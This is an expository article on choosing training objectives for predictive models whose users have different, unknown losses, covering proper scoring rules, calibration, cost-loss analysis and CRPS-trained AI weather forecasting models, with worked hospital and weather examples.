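# Training predictive models for users with unknown and differing loss functions

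## Forecasts, decisions and losses: the basic ideas

A predictive model uses the information available about a case to forecast something still unknown, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers train the model by choosing a numerical score for errors and adjusting the model to get the best average score they can on past cases. Other people then act on the forecasts. The loss an error causes them seldom matches its score in training, and when a model has many users, the losses differ from user to user. The developers may know none of these losses. Researchers in statistics, economics, meteorology and machine learning have studied how to choose a training objective in this situation, and most of their work rests on a few ideas about forecasts, decisions and losses.

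Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe a typical case in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. A company sells a model that takes an image of a skin lesion and returns probabilities for various skin diseases. It sells the same model to many healthcare providers, who have different treatments available and face different losses when they make a wrong decision about a patient. Even a single provider's losses change when a new treatment becomes available. Each provider can reasonably worry that the company trained the model for someone else's losses.

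To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is only one disease and two hospitals. One hospital can offer a cream with mild side effects, and the other can offer only surgery.

### Losses, best responses and regret

Write $y=1$ if the patient has the disease and $y=0$ if not. A user's loss function $\ell(a,y)$ gives the cost that the user bears after taking action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Nobody knows $y$ at the time of the decision, so the user works with the expected loss, which is the average of the two possible costs weighted by their probabilities. If the forecast probability of disease is $p$, action $a$ has expected loss

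$$(1-p)\,\ell(a,0)+p\,\ell(a,1).$$

The user's best response, which statisticians also call the Bayes act, is the action with the smallest expected loss under the forecast. It is the right action if the forecast is true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends that classifiers in general be used this way, by first estimating the probability and then using an explicit table of costs to find the decision with the lowest expected cost.

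The simplest user has two actions, to treat or to leave alone. Let a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) cost $c$, let a miss (leaving a sick patient untreated) cost $1-c$, and let correct choices cost nothing. Treating then has expected loss $(1-p)c$ and leaving alone has expected loss $p(1-c)$. Treating is cheaper when

$$c-pc < p-pc,$$

and since $pc$ cancels, this means $p>c$. Such a threshold user acts exactly when the forecast probability exceeds $c$.

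Nearly every two-action problem can be reduced to the form in which the costs add up to one. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic medical version, due to Pauker and Kassirer, which starts from four utilities, one for each combination of treated or untreated and sick or healthy. The decision depends on the harm $H$ of treating a healthy patient instead of leaving them alone, and the benefit $B$ of treating a sick one. The doctor should treat when $pB>(1-p)H$, which gives a threshold of $c=H/(H+B)$. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same ratio and adds that it is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the threshold they choose. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more,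 but not if it were lower. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because $0.8/0.2=4$.

In this example, the hospital with the cream has a threshold of 0.1, the hospital with the surgery has a threshold of 0.5, and both receive a forecast of 0.3.

| Hospital | Expected loss if it treats | Expected loss if it does not | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
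| Cream, $c=0.1$ | $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ | $0.3\times0.9=0.27$ | Treat |
| Surgery, $c=0.5$ | $0.7\times0.5=0.35$ | $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ | Leave alone |

The two hospitals correctly make opposite decisions, so a model that returned only "treat" or "leave alone" would be wrong for one of them.

Regret is the loss a user suffered by following the forecasts minus the loss under some alternative, which differs between papers. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, compare the user with someone who best-responds every time to the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event happened. This regret can be negative, if the forecasts were more useful to the user than the base rate. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a stricter alternative, the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight, for turning forecasts into actions. This regret is never negative,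 because best-responding to the forecasts is one of the rules in the comparison.

Suppose every patient in a group gets a forecast of 0.05, but 30% of them have the disease. The hospital with the cream treats nobody and loses 0.27 per patient, when it would have lost only 0.07 by treating everybody. Its regret is 0.20 per patient on either definition. The surgical hospital would not have treated these patients even at a forecast of 0.3, so the same forecasts cause it no regret.

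### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(p,y)$ is a penalty for forecasting $p$ when the outcome is $y$. Some authors write it as a reward, which only flips the signs. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has expected score $(1-q)S(p,0)+qS(p,1)$. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than $p=q$, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who wants a low score should report exactly what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. The definition also applies to outcomes with more than two values, with a full distribution in place of $p$. Single-number forecasts, such as a mean, need a related notion.

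The best-known example is the Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, which Brier proposed in 1950. Its expected value when the true probability is $q$ is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q = (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, and the last term does not depend on the forecast, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not. The derivative of its expected value is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is negative below $p=q$ and positive above it, so the log score is strictly proper too. If an event happens after a forecast of zero, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score. For this reason, many theorems about "all proper scores" cover only bounded scores, which excludes the log score.

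Replacing the squared error with the absolute error $|y-p|$ is enough to lose properness. If the true probability is 0.3, forecasting 0.3 has an expected penalty of $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3=0.42$, while forecasting zero has one of only 0.30. A forecaster minimizes the expected absolute error by rounding every belief to zero or one.

### Users and proper scores are the same thing

A short argument connects the two kinds of penalty introduced so far, the user's loss and the forecaster's score. The rest of the theory depends on this argument.

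For any user with loss $\ell$, let $a(p)$ be their best response to a forecast of $p$. We can score the forecast by the user's resulting loss, $S(p,y)=\ell(a(p),y)$. If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $q$ leads the user to $a(q)$, which by definition has the lowest expected loss of any action. Any other forecast $p$ leads the user to $a(p)$, which cannot do better. So no forecast has a lower expected score than the true probability, which means $S$ is proper.

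This construction works for any number of actions and costs of any size. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, uses it to build a proper score from an arbitrary decision problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove the result for yes-or-no events as their Lemma 3. They also point out that a user's regret against the base rate equals the regret of the forecasts under that user's score, because regret is the difference between two scores.

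Conversely, every proper score $S$ is the loss of some user who responds optimally to forecasts. This user's possible actions are the probabilities themselves, and they lose $S(r,y)$ after choosing $r$. Because $S$ is proper, their best response to a forecast of $p$ is to choose $p$, so their loss from following the forecast is $S(p,y)$. Foster and Hart prove both directions and credit the equivalence to Savage's work of 1971. Such a user may need infinitely many actions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that one action per segment is enough if the expected score of a truthful forecast, plotted against $p$, consists of finitely many straight segments. A threshold user's curve is the smaller of $(1-p)c$ and $p(1-c)$, two straight lines that meet at $p=c$. The Brier score's curve is $p(1-p)$, which has no straight segments.

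*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization (2026)* restates the equivalence for yes-or-no outcomes and uses it to extend a method for sequence-predicting models to unknown decision problems.

Not knowing a user's loss function therefore means not knowing which proper score reflects their losses. Developers who choose a score for training also choose a user, even if unintentionally, though sometimes that user is a composite. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation (2025)*, for example, connects the Brier score to an average over users with different decision thresholds.

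The equivalence also shows why a model trained for one customer can fail another. The cream hospital's score gives a loss of 0.1 if $p>0.1$ and the patient is healthy, 0.9 if $p\le0.1$ and the patient is sick, and 0 otherwise. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts such as 0.11 and 0.99 lead to the same treatment and the same loss. A model trained on this score alone needs to learn only whether each patient's risk is above 0.1, but the surgical hospital needs to know whether it is above 0.5.

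### The true probability, and why models miss it

A single forecast, the true conditional probability of disease, would suit both hospitals and every other user. Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives about a patient, here an image. The true conditional probability $p^*(x)$ is the probability of disease among patients with the same $x$. A user's overall expected loss is the average of the expected losses at each value of $x$, and the user can choose an action separately for each value. The best action at each value depends on $x$ only through $p^*(x)$. So whatever their loss, a user who best-responds to $p^*(x)$ does at least as well as with any other rule based on the same information.

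*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) presents this result for risk-neutral users, who care about their average loss. Such a user can discard everything about $x$ except this probability. However, the result is relative to the information the model receives. Adding a biopsy result to $x$ would give a sharper $p^*$.

Developers do not know $p^*$ and have to estimate it from a finite number of past cases. If 20 earlier patients had exactly the same features and the true probability was 0.3, the observed share of sick patients would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, enough to put it on the wrong side of many thresholds. Simeone also warns that if a user estimates the value of a fixed action from observed frequencies, the true value falls short of the estimate about half the time in large samples. In practice, no two photographs of lesions are identical, so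 developers have to use data from patients who are merely similar.

They do this by restricting the model to some family of functions. Gneiting and Raftery explain that if the family contains the true probabilities, minimizing the average of any strictly proper score leads to the true parameters as the sample grows. Dawid adds that the resulting estimator is not necessarily efficient, so a poorly chosen score can still require more data than a better one would.

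A family of models that does not contain the true probabilities is misspecified. Suppose the family allows only risks that rise steadily with the diameter of a lesion, but the disease is most common in very small and very large lesions. More data will not fix this, because every model in the family is wrong for some lesions. The choice of score now determines for which lesions the fitted model is wrong.

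Suppose a patient's true probability is again 0.3, and one model gives 0.05 while another gives 0.55. Both are off by 0.25, so their expected Brier scores are equal. The log score favours 0.55, with an expected penalty of 0.74 against 0.93 (in natural logarithms). The cream hospital also does better with 0.55, which leads it to treat, at an expected loss of 0.07 instead of 0.27. The surgical hospital does better with 0.05, which leads it not to operate, at an expected loss of 0.15 instead of 0.35. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions (2025)* likewise gives an example in which two losses rank two imprecise predictions in different orders. If a model had given the true probability, no other forecast would have had a lower expected penalty under any proper score, but proper scores can rank incorrect forecasts differently.

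### Calibration is not informativeness

Since perfect forecasts are out of reach, one might ask for calibrated forecasts instead. Forecasts are calibrated if, for each value $p$, the event happens in a fraction $p$ of the cases given forecast $p$. Kleinberg and colleagues measure miscalibration by taking the absolute difference between the predicted and actual number of events for each forecast value, then adding up these differences. If 100 patients get a forecast of 0.3 and 40 of them are sick, that forecast value adds $|30-40|=10$ to the total.

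If forecasts are calibrated, the disease rate among all patients with forecast $p$ is $p$. The user's expected-loss calculation is therefore correct for that group, and no other rule based on the forecast alone can have a lower expected loss than the best response. Simeone stresses that this holds only on average over the group. Some patients in the group may have much higher risks than others.

A model that gives every patient the base rate puts them all in one group, which hides any differences in their risk. The model is still calibrated, because the event happens in exactly that share of cases. Weather forecasters call such forecasts climatological. Gneiting and Raftery describe them as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning the concentration of the forecast distribution.

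In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have a true risk of 0.5 and half have a true risk of 0.1, so the base rate is 0.3. One model predicts 0.3 for everyone, and another predicts each patient's true risk. Both are calibrated. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 0.2 treats all 1,000 patients under the first model, which produces 700 false alarms with a loss of 0.2 each, or 140 in total. Under the second model, it treats only the high-risk half, which produces 250 false alarms with a loss of 0.2 each and 50 misses with a loss of 0.8 each, or 90 in total. Its regret against the base rate is therefore $90 - 140 = -50$. A hospital with a threshold of 0.05 treats everyone under either model, so its loss is the same under both.

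The two models have different Brier scores, although both are calibrated. Foster and Hart recall a classic decomposition of the score into a calibration part, which measures how far forecasts are from observed frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecasts sort the cases. The calibration part is zero for both models. The refinement part, where lower is better, is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ for the base-rate model and $\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac12(0.09)=0.17$ for the other.

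How informative a predictor is also depends on the user. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, imagines an outcome with two dimensions and two equally calibrated predictors. The first is perfect on one dimension and useless on the other, and the second is the reverse. Which one a user should prefer depends on that user's loss. Once developers have trained for one loss, it is hard to recover the predictor that another loss would have produced.

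## Train one full probability forecast for everyone

The standard approach to unknown losses is to leave them out of training. Developers pick a strictly proper scoring rule, fit the model by minimizing the average score over past cases, and publish the full probability forecast. Each user then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under that forecast, using their own loss function. With enough data and a model family that contains the true probabilities, training on the Brier score or the log score leads to the same forecast, so developers don't need to agree on which hypothetical user the score represents.

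This approach also divides the work by expertise. A weather service understands the atmosphere, a road authority knows what salt and accidents cost, and neither has to learn the other's business. The authority can keep its costs private, and if the price of salt doubles, it can apply the new price to the same forecast. A user whom nobody thought of during training can also use the model as it is.

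Expected losses can differ from the losses users actually suffer, though. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a condition under which the two are equal over a finite set of decisions. When cases are grouped by the user's loss if the event happens, and separately by the loss if it doesn't, the forecast probabilities in every group must add up to the number of events that happen in it. Suppose a road authority leaves its roads unsalted on 60 nights when ice would cost the same amount in accidents, and the probabilities of ice on those nights add up to 3. If ice forms on any three of the nights, the expected cost of accidents equals the actual cost. If the forecasts meet the condition under each of two policies, the policy with the lower expected loss also has the lower actual loss. The proof is simple arithmetic and does not assume that true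 probabilities exist.

### One ratio for each user

Weather forecasting is a good test of this approach because a single forecast reaches many people. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the company's latest weather model is now in Search, Gemini, Maps, Google Maps Platform and Cloud. The model's developers cannot know how much a wrong forecast would harm each person who looks up tomorrow's rain.

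Meteorologists describe such users with the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952. A user can pay $C$ to prepare for bad weather, or do nothing and lose $L$ if it comes. If the probability of bad weather is $p$, doing nothing has an expected cost of $pL$, so the user should prepare when $pL>C$, or equivalently when $p>C/L$.

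This is a threshold user with $c=C/L$. When the event happens, the user pays at least $C$ whatever they do. Subtracting this unavoidable amount and dividing all the costs by $L$ leaves the threshold user's costs, which are $c$ for a false alarm, $1-c$ for a miss and zero for a correct decision.

Relative economic value (REV) measures how much a forecast saves a user, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

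$$\text{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{forecast}}$ is the user's average expense with the forecast, $E_{\text{perfect}}$ is the expense with perfect foresight, and $E_{\text{clim}}$ is the expense of a user who knows only the base rate and so either always or never prepares. A perfect forecast has a REV of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing has a REV of 0.

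Suppose frost comes on 10 of 100 nights. A calibrated forecast gives a probability of 0.6 on 10 nights (with 6 frosts), 0.15 on 20 nights (with 3 frosts) and about 0.014 on the other 70 (with 1 frost). Two fruit growers would each lose 1,000 if frost hit their crop unprotected. One can switch on sprinklers for 50 a night, and the other has to hire a helicopter for 500.

| | Sprinklers | Helicopter |
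|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss ratio | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Nights protected, using the forecast | 30 | 10 |
| Expense with the forecast | 1,500 + 1,000 = 2,500 | 5,000 + 4,000 = 9,000 |
| Expense with the base rate only | 5,000 (always protect) | 10,000 (never protect) |
| Expense with perfect foresight | 500 | 5,000 |
| REV | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The same forecast is much more valuable to one grower than to the other, so researchers plot REV against the cost-loss ratio instead of reporting one number.

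### Why training on squared error blurs a forecast

Developers trained the first generation of AI weather models to predict a single future state of the atmosphere with the smallest squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on exactly one of two towns, and each is equally likely. A forecast that puts all the rain over one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right. If it is wrong, it is off by 50 mm in both towns, which meteorologists call the double penalty, and its total squared error is $50^2+50^2=5{,}000$. Its average error is therefore 2,500. A forecast of 25 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of $25^2+25^2=1{,}250$, so training favours it, even though 25 mm will certainly not fall in both towns.

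If one town's drains overflow at 40 mm, its council needs to know that the probability of exceeding 40 mm is 0.5, but an average forecast of 25 mm suggests that the town is safe. Averages can also mislead users who combine several variables. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, the average wind vector is zero, which looks like calm weather. Price and colleagues found a large negative bias of this kind in the wind speeds they computed from GraphCast, an earlier model that Google DeepMind had trained on squared error.

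For a yes-or-no event, squared error is the Brier score and causes no such trouble, because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. But the mean of a rainfall distribution leaves out most of what the drains' owner needs.

Weather services usually publish a distribution as an ensemble, a set of simulated futures called members. If 30 of 50 members predict more than 40 mm of rain in a town, the forecast probability of this is 0.6. Physics-based ensembles are made by running a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions. AI models can produce members in two main ways.

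GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in small steps into a weather map. Different noise leads to a different map. Each map is sharp, even though the network is trained with squared error, because the network's input at each step includes the partly refined map. Once that map places the storm over one town, the network's best guess no longer spreads the storm across two towns.

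The other way is to feed random numbers into an ordinary network and train it with a score for whole distributions. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, used this method at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In their wind maps for ten days ahead, the version trained on squared error lost detail, while the new one showed no visible blurring. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used a similar method for FGN, the design behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3.

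### The continuous ranked probability score

Both teams trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. If the outcome turns out to be $y$, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y\le z]$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each level $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at most $z$. The CRPS adds these up over every possible level. A forecaster who reports the true distribution gets the best expected score on each question, so the CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts of a single quantity with a finite mean.

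An equivalent formula suits ensembles better. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the outcome. The second term rewards spread, offsetting part of the distance that is unavoidable in an honest forecast of an uncertain quantity.

In either of the two towns, the rainfall will be 0 or 50 mm with equal probability. A single number has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, which averages 25 for any number between 0 and 50. A forecast that gives both amounts a probability of one half also has an average distance of 25 from the outcome, but the second term subtracts $\tfrac12\times25=12.5$. Its expected score is 12.5, half that of any of those single numbers.

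Training can work with very few draws per case. Alet and colleagues use two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and score them with

$$\tfrac12|x_1-y|+\tfrac12|x_2-y|-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

This is the "fair" CRPS. The ordinary estimate also compares each draw with itself, which understates the spread. For two draws from the true rainfall distribution, the ordinary estimate averages 18.75, and the fair one averages the correct 12.5. But if $x_1$ equals the outcome exactly, the fair score is zero wherever $x_2$ lies, so training doesn't correct $x_2$ even if its value is absurd. Lang and colleagues fix this by training on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

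### Results from weather models

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 2019 weather. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). It was also more valuable to users with small cost-loss ratios, which are typical for severe weather. For one-day-ahead forecasts of heatwaves severe enough to occur only about once in seven years, its REV was 1.9 times that of ENS at a ratio of 0.05. For tropical cyclones at a ratio of 0.01, its REV was higher than that of ENS by 11% at one day ahead, 38% at three days and 106% at five days.

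These REV figures are upper limits in one respect, because for each cost-loss ratio Price and colleagues used the probability threshold that gave the highest value in hindsight, instead of $C/L$ itself. Halving every probability would therefore leave a model's REV unchanged. The figures measure how well the forecasts separate dangerous days from safe ones, but users who take the probabilities at face value get the full value only if the forecasts are also calibrated. The spread of GenCast's ensemble usually matched the size of its errors, which is a good sign, but an average over the whole globe is weak evidence about rare events.

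Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS improved on the physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most upper-air variables. FGN then had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets in 2023, by 6.5% on average. FGN's REV for cyclone tracks was higher at almost all cost-loss ratios for which either model was useful, and its track forecasts three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The company has made the model open source, so people it has never dealt with can run it for their own purposes.

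The newest model in this line, *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), is again trained on CRPS. It improves on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for upper-air variables, equivalent to roughly six hours of lead time. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, it was about 10% better than the current version of ECMWF's AI ensemble in the first week of the forecast. Its rain probabilities are better calibrated than those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were overconfident. The largest gains are in predicting whether it will rain at all, and Rasp and colleagues stop their tests at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain is too rare to score reliably. The evidence is therefore much better for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella than for a drain owner who needs to prepare for heavy rain.

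All these CRPS models are trained on a score that treats each place and variable separately, so it doesn't measure how places vary together. In the storm example, a forecast that drew each town's rainfall independently would have a perfect CRPS in both towns. But it would give a probability of 0.25 to a flood in both and 0.25 to a flood in neither, when exactly one will flood. A county with a single pump crew would plan badly with that forecast. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their training score does not rule out this error. When they tested FGN over whole regions, it also beat GenCast, by 8.7% on averages and 7.5% on maximums. They suspect that FGN's design explains this result. All the randomness in one member's forecast step comes from 32 random numbers that the network shares across the entire globe, so distant places cannot vary independently.

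The choice of weights in training also matters for a real network, and can leave some users with a worse forecast. A perfect network would be unaffected as long as the weights were positive, because the true distribution of each variable would still minimize the weighted sum of CRPS values. Lang and colleagues weighted each level of the atmosphere in proportion to its air pressure, so a level in the stratosphere at 50 hectopascals counted for one twentieth as much as a level near the ground. Their model forecasts the stratosphere worse than the physics-based ensemble does, and they believe this weighting is the cause. The problem was smaller in a version with a minimum weight of 0.2, though that version also had a coarser grid.

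### Two hospitals and one test

Such a conflict can arise even when every forecast is perfectly calibrated. For example, suppose the cream hospital and the surgical hospital again have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, and 40% of their patients have the disease. Two laboratory tests with independent results are available, but the company can build only one into its model.

Test U splits the patients into two halves with risks of 0.2 and 0.6. Test V identifies 10% of the patients as certainly free of the disease and leaves the other 90% with a risk of $0.4/0.9\approx0.444$. Each model outputs exactly these risks. The true probability depends on both tests, so a family of models that can use only one is misspecified.

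| Per patient | Model with U | Model with V |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| Expected log score | 0.587 | 0.618 |
| Loss of the cream hospital, $c=0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Loss of the surgical hospital, $c=0.5$ | 0.15 | 0.20 |

U does better than V on both standard scores. With U, however, the cream hospital treats everyone, because even the lower risk of 0.2 is above its threshold. It unnecessarily treats the 60% who are healthy, so its loss is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$, the same as with no model. With V, it doesn't treat the 10% who are certainly healthy, and its loss falls to $0.5\times0.1=0.05$.

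For the surgical hospital, V is the useless model. No forecast exceeds 0.5, so the hospital operates on nobody and misses every case, for a loss of $0.4\times0.5=0.20$. With U, it operates on the high-risk half. False alarms then make up 20% of all patients and misses 10%, so the loss is $(0.2+0.1)\times0.5=0.15$. U therefore has a REV of 0 for the cream hospital and 0.25 for the surgical one, while V has a REV of about 0.17 for the cream hospital and 0 for the surgical one.

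The same calculation for other thresholds shows that V is better for every user with $c$ below 0.25, and U is better for every user with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.6. Above 0.6, neither model leads to treatment, so their losses are equal. The Brier and log scores each combine the losses of users with many different thresholds, and U scores better overall on both. More data would not change this, and neither would recalibration, because both models are already calibrated. The company could sell U to one hospital and V to the other, but then it would no longer be training one forecast for everyone.

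Limits on the model's form can cause the same conflict, even when the model can use every feature. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features between 0.1 and 1 and a true probability of $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. A threshold user should act when this probability exceeds $c$, or equivalently when $(1-c)x_1>c\,x_2$. The boundary between acting and not acting is the line $x_2=x_1$ at $c=0.5$ and the steeper line $x_2=4x_1$ at $c=0.2$. A linear model converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, so its boundaries for different thresholds are parallel and it cannot fit both lines. Gopalan and colleagues note that recalibrating the model does not help, because this changes the probability assigned to each boundary but not the boundary's direction.

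### Richer models shrink the conflict

Defenders of the standard answer can reply that both examples handicap the model. If the company builds in both tests, the forecasts are 0 for 10% of patients, 0.222 for 45% and 0.667 for 45%. The Brier score falls to 0.178, and every strictly proper score prefers this model to either of the others. The cream hospital now loses 0.05 per patient and the surgical hospital 0.125, so each does at least as well as with its favourite single test. The linear model is just as easy to repair. If its inputs are the logarithms of the two features, an ordinary logistic regression can represent the true probability exactly, because

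$$\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln x_1-\ln x_2)}}.$$

The richer model does not have to be perfect. Suppose it forecasts $p$ when the true probability is $q$. The expected losses of a threshold user's two actions differ by $|q-c|$, and the user chooses the wrong one only if $c$ lies between $p$ and $q$, so the mistake adds at most $|p-q|$ to the expected loss. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by the average of $(p-q)^2$, and the average of $|p-q|$ is at most the square root of that excess. So if a model's expected Brier score is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, any threshold user's expected loss per case is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ higher than it would be with the true probabilities. The model with U is 0.022 above the minimum, which guarantees a difference of no more than 0.149. The actual differences are 0.01 for the cream hospital and 0.025 for the surgical one.

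The weather results fit this reply fairly well. FGN improved on GenCast for nearly every variable and nearly every cost-loss ratio, so few users have a reason to prefer the older model. One exception is WeatherNext 3. It predicts the paths and strength of cyclones slightly better than WeatherNext 2 on average, but Rasp and colleagues found that its ensembles tend to be more overconfident about cyclones' strength and size. A user who prepares for an unlikely but severe storm could be worse off with it than with WeatherNext 2.

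Developers also cannot observe $\varepsilon$. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, object that nobody can tell whether a model has reached the minimum of a proper score, because nobody knows the true distribution. A company that has only tried U sees a Brier score of 0.200 and perfect calibration. It cannot tell from those numbers that 0.178 was possible, or that some of its customers get no benefit from the model.

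The guarantee is also weakest for users with low thresholds. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, as in the cyclone example, can keep their loss to at most 0.01 per case without any forecast by always preparing. If a model is within 0.001 of the best Brier score, the guarantee limits the harm from its errors to about 0.03 per case, three times what this user could lose by ignoring the model. The model would have to be within 0.0001 of the best score for the guarantee to be useful to them.

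## Weight the training score by a guess about users' stakes

In the example with two laboratory tests, the Brier and log scores both favoured test U. Compared with test V, U lowers the surgical hospital's loss by 0.05 per patient and raises the cream hospital's by 0.01. A company that added up its customers' losses would also choose U, unless it counted the cream hospital's losses more than five times as heavily as the surgical hospital's. The standard scores also have a weighting of users' losses built in.

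In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) derive how any proper score for a yes-or-no event weights different decision thresholds. No score is neutral, so they suggest choosing one that puts most of its weight on the thresholds that matter to the expected users. The model still outputs a probability, but training penalizes more heavily the errors that would hurt those users.

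### The weights inside a proper score

Take a proper score $S(p,y)$ that changes smoothly with the forecast $p$, and write $S'$ for its slope. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is lowest at $p=q$, so its slope there is zero:

$$(1-q)\,S'(q,0)+q\,S'(q,1)=0.$$

It follows that $S'(q,0)/q$ equals $-S'(q,1)/(1-q)$. Call this common value $\pi(q)$. The slopes of the two penalties are then $S'(p,0)=p\,\pi(p)$ and $S'(p,1)=-(1-p)\,\pi(p)$, and the slope of the expected score at any forecast $p$ is $(p-q)\,\pi(p)$. A proper score cannot improve as the forecast moves away from $q$, so $\pi$ is never negative. If perfect forecasts cost nothing, integrating the slopes gives

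$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,\pi(c)\,dc,\qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,\pi(c)\,dc.$$

These are sums of threshold users' losses. If a healthy patient gets a forecast of $p$, every user whose threshold $c$ is below $p$ treats the patient and loses $c$. If the patient is sick, every user whose threshold $c$ is $p$ or more withholds treatment and loses $1-c$. The score adds up these losses, weighting those of users with threshold $c$ by $\pi(c)$.

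In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Schervish proved a more general version that also covers scores with jumps. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein reads the theorem as a way to put a practical value on a belief. Averaging the losses from all the decisions someone might base on the belief gives a proper score.

A constant weight of $\pi(c)=2$ gives the Brier score:

$$\int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2,\qquad \int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2.$$

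The weight $\pi(c)=1/(c(1-c))$ gives the log score:

$$\int_0^p \frac{dc}{1-c}=-\log(1-p),\qquad \int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\log p.$$

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right when users act above 0.5, puts all its weight on $c=0.5$.

The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to extreme ones. The log score's total weight is 0.70 on thresholds between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.41 on those between 0.4 and 0.5. This partly offsets how small the loss from a false alarm is for users with low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.01, the weight is about 101, which raises a false alarm's loss from 0.01 to about 1 but also raises a miss's loss from 0.99 to 100.

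Both scores are symmetric, so they give thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 equal weight. *Evaluating Probabilities* argues against using symmetric scores by default, develops a family of asymmetric ones, and applies one to rain forecasts. Symmetry is an especially odd assumption in medicine, where a miss is often much worse than a false alarm.

The weight also has to reflect the size of each user's stakes, which is lost when each user's costs are scaled to add up to one. Suppose a false alarm costs one clinic €10 and a miss costs it €90, while the same errors cost another clinic €1 and €9. Both have a threshold of 0.1, but the clinic with the larger costs should count ten times as much.

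### A score for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2

Suppose the company sells only to clinics with mild treatments. It believes that their thresholds lie between 0.05 and 0.2 and knows nothing else about them. It can spread a total weight of 1 evenly over this range, so that $\pi(c)=1/0.15$ inside it and zero outside. For forecasts in the range, the integrals give

$$S(p,0)=\frac{p^2-0.05^2}{0.3},\qquad S(p,1)=\frac{(1-p)^2-0.8^2}{0.3}.$$

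A forecast below 0.05 gets the same penalty as 0.05, and a forecast above 0.2 gets the same penalty as 0.2. Apart from constants and a change of scale, this score is the Brier score after moving each forecast to the nearest point in the range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes a clipped Brier score of this type for comparing classifiers.

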